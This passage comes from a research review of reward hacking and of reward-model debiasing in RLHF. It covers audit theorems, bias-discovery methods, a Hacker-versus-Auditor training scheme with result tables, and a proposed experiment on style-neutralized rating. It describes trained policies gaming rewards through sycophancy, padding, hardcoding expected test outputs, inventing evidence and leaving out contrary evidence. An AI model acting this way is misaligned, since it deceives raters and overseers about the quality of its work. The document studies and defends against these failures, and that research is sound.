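The theorem shows that audit scores can mislead, not that they usually do. It also requires an audit set that differs from the chatbot's own answers. An auditor who samples from the reference policy instead can see the correlations in the table. If the auditor also knew the true rewards, weighting each sampled answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ would reproduce the trained policy's averages. Under strong optimization, though, this takes a very large sample because a few answers carry nearly all the weight.

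There is some evidence that benchmark scores mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. They also cite Malik and colleagues (2026), who observed that high benchmark scores can fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

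### What an auditor has to measure

Lamparth and colleagues' second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that an auditor who also has the answers of the policies trained before and after the repair can always identify the outcome. This is almost true by definition, because the outcomes depend only on changes in average true reward and in the averages of undeserving features, and the auditor can calculate both from those answers. But the calculation requires two inputs that are hard to get: the true reward of new answers, which developers can't normally compute, and a list of undeserving features.

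Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a successful repair should test the repaired reward with best-of-N selection or a short training run, then report the changes in true reward and off-target features. They want researchers to track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and to report the scale of the reward before and after the repair. They also recommend testing at least two starting models from different families, since the theorem shows how much can depend on the starting model.

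For real experiments, they count a change only if it exceeds the sampling error, but they don't correct for the number of features tested. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, an auditor would report relocation about 40% of the time even if nothing had moved. They accept these false alarms to miss fewer real shifts.

None of the 30 papers in the survey reports enough to establish a clean success. Twelve report gains but don't track a stated list of off-target features. Five found that true reward fell in some setting, and the other 13 didn't measure how true reward changed in the trained policy.

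No paper in the survey measured how confident the trained policy's answers sound, even though a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models favor answers without hedges. The benchmarks don't fill this gap because RewardBench, its successor and RM-Bench use fixed answers, while length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena compare the models' own answers but don't report features the repair didn't target. For most published repairs, it is therefore unknown whether pressure relocated, and the missing measurements aren't evidence that it did.

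Even an auditor who follows every recommendation can rule out relocation only among the measured features, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that stopped padding its answers and started leaving out contrary evidence would pass a check of length, confidence and sycophancy, unless the measure of true reward penalized the omission.

The definition of relocation also excludes some shifts onto content. It covers only features that don't themselves affect true reward, so a shift from padding to invented evidence wouldn't count, because invented evidence makes an answer worse. If quality fell and nothing else moved, the result would count as overcorrection. An auditor who wants to test the residual-channel view should count fabrications separately, however the outcome is classified.

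### Repairs that aim beyond a list

Ideally, a reward would give an answer the same score if its length changed and nothing else did. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this requirement, which is called *counterfactual invariance*. The method can't enforce it directly, because it is very hard to shorten a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else. Instead, it sorts answers into bins by length and penalizes the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between bins.

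Matching distributions is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. A reward that favors long essays and short replies to quick questions could still have similar scores in every length bin. Forcing the bins to match can also overcorrect if long answers are better.

The developer still has to name the feature. Wang and colleagues report success with length, sycophancy and two other named biases. To study sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%. Adding the flaw themselves made it easy to measure, but success against it is weak evidence about flaws nobody has identified.

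A longer list of biases makes it harder to search for the best correction settings. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five style biases at once by adjusting selected neurons in the reward model. With seven possible settings for each bias, there are 16,807 combinations, and the search tried 100 of them. Each additional bias would multiply the number of combinations by seven. The search also chose the settings using 500 fixed benchmark items, so they may work less well on the answers a model gives after training, which can differ from the answers used in the audit.

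Some methods don't need a list of features. Lamparth and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues (2025), who add training pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt and always loses. If the question is about Everest, for example, a well-formatted answer about tax law loses to a plain one about boiling points, so formatting alone predicts the winner less well. But these pairs do nothing to discourage an invented measurement from the summit, because it is on topic.

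In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate each text, some that deserve reward and some that are spurious. They prove that the deserving variables can be recovered from data even without a proxy for the spurious ones, and they report more robust reward models on synthetic and real data. The guarantee depends on their assumptions about how text is generated. Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone can't fully identify which features cause true reward, so a developer would need some other reason to believe those assumptions.

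Bad answers can also score well by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show that one lucky comparison can lead DPO and similar methods to give a poor answer substantial probability, even when the data cover the good answers well. Staying close to the starting model doesn't reliably prevent this. Their method puts less trust in answers with few comparisons, without singling out any features. Policies trained with it beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and kept or improved their accuracy on grade-school mathematics. But the method addresses chance errors. If raters consistently accept invented evidence, more comparisons will only reinforce the mistake.

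### Searching for unknown biases

Some methods search automatically for features that belong on the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, tested the explanations by altering the answers, and identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. Further training against these biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy. The benchmarks are fixed, so the gains don't show how a policy would behave if it were trained on the repaired rewards.

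*UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers without specifying in advance what to look for, and found known patterns in length, formatting and the language of refusals. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the benchmark's verdict almost perfectly. This may not be a bias, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. In another category, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The paper notes that this could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search had no way to express what was there. Such searches are likely to miss invented evidence, because a false measurement can look exactly like a real one.

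### Training an opponent

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use an opponent to find flaws. They train a "Hacker" policy to get high scores from a fixed reward model, alongside an "Auditor", a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, which keeps learning from the Hacker's new tricks. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train a fresh policy on a new reward:

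$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much reward doubtful answers lose. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.89$, the average for genuine answers in one test, keeps 79% of its reward, while an answer with $A = 0.21$, the average for exploits, keeps 4%.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor. Code gaming means cheating on visible tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

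| | Before training | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Hidden tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy and code gaming are failures of content, so this is good evidence that developers can reduce some exploitation of content under optimization without losing much usefulness. An Auditor trained only on length exploits also cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. Different exploits seem to leave similar traces in a reward model, so one repair can work against several of them.

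Beigi and colleagues call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The same objection applies to their frozen Auditor, because the reward multiplied by its estimate is also a fixed reward. The Auditor misclassified 5% to 9% of exploits as genuine answers, and stronger optimization would favor those exploits. They argue that ordinary training exerts less pressure than a Hacker built to evade detection, which is plausible for the training lengths they tested.

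The method also relies on knowing which answers are true. Beigi and colleagues checked their examples of genuine answers against known results, and they acknowledge that the Auditor may miss failures caused by the preference data itself. If raters had approved a convincing falsehood that nobody checked, the Auditor would have learned to treat it as genuine.

These experiments don't show whether repeated repair converges. To find out, researchers could train a new Hacker after every repair, with the same computing budget each time, and measure the loss in quality. Losses of 40, 20 and 10 points over three rounds would suggest that useful exploits are running out, while losses of 40, 25 and 24 would suggest that the Hacker keeps finding replacements. Lamparth and colleagues warn that without such measurements, each round can relocate a bias that the next round has to fix.

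### An experiment to separate the two views

A direct test would change what raters see and keep everything else the same. It needs tasks with known answers, such as programs with hidden tests and questions about long documents. Raters should be able to check some of the answers in the time allowed but not others, because neutralization may fail only where raters can't recognize quality.

Researchers would collect pairs of answers and randomly assign raters to three groups. The first group would see the original answers. The second would see them rewritten in one plain style at similar length, with every claim and expression of uncertainty preserved. The third would see rewrites that keep each answer's original style, to show whether rewriting itself changes the ratings. Independent checkers would compare the claims before and after rewriting.

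Each set of ratings then trains its own reward model. The one trained on plain answers must also score plain rewrites of the policy's answers during policy training. Otherwise it would score headings and padding that were absent from its training data, and its scores could be unreliable.

The researchers would use each reward model for best-of-N selection, with N from 4 to 1,024, and for reinforcement learning to several KL distances. They would compare policies at equal KL distance so that a weaker reward isn't mistaken for a better one. They should test two families of starting models and repeat the training many times. In Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment, four runs at the strongest penalty gave a margin of error of about ±11.5 percentage points for accuracy. With similar variation, reducing that margin to ±5 points would take about 21 runs per condition.

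New raters would then judge the trained policies' answers, both as written and in plain style. If they saw each policy's answers only in the style used for its training ratings, a difference in scores between policies could come from how the answers were displayed rather than how the policies were trained.

Researchers should report both the false approval rate and the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, because the false approval rate covers only wrong answers. Suppose ordinary ratings produce a policy that is right 60% of the time, and raters accept half of its wrong answers. Suppose neutralized ratings produce one that is right 75% of the time, and raters accept 60% of its wrong answers. The false approval rate has risen from 50% to 60%, but the share of all answers that are wrong but approved has fallen from 20% to 15%.

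Researchers should also measure stated confidence, sycophancy, invented sources, unsupported figures, omitted contrary evidence and programs that pass only the visible tests. An automated search comparing the policies' answers could look for changes not on this list. Finally, experts who don't know which policy wrote an answer would look for errors in a mixture of right and wrong answers, with a limit of perhaps an hour each. The researchers would record how long each error took to find and how many the experts missed.

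The two views predict different results as optimization pressure increases:

| Measurement | Residual-channel view | Cost view |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | The gap closes as pressure rises | Stays lower with neutralization |
| Share of all answers both wrong and approved | Returns to the level without neutralization | Stays lower with neutralization |
| Accuracy | The early advantage disappears | The advantage lasts or grows |
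| Fabrication and other off-target features | Rise more with neutralization | Rise too little to cancel the gain |
| Expert time per error | Longer with neutralization | Similar or shorter |

Some results would support neither view. If accuracy fell as soon as raters saw plain answers and no off-target feature increased, the likely cause would be overcorrection. If the false approval rate stayed lower but experts needed much longer to find the remaining errors, neutralization would have made deception rarer but harder to detect. The cost view fails only if the false approval rate doesn't improve and errors don't become easier to find.

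The researchers would need to decide in advance how small a difference counts as the curves meeting. With false approval near 50%, measuring the difference between two policies to within 3 percentage points takes about 2,100 independent ratings of each policy's wrong answers. Curves that stay apart throughout the tested range could still meet under stronger optimization, so whether the gap is shrinking matters as well as its size at the highest pressure tested.
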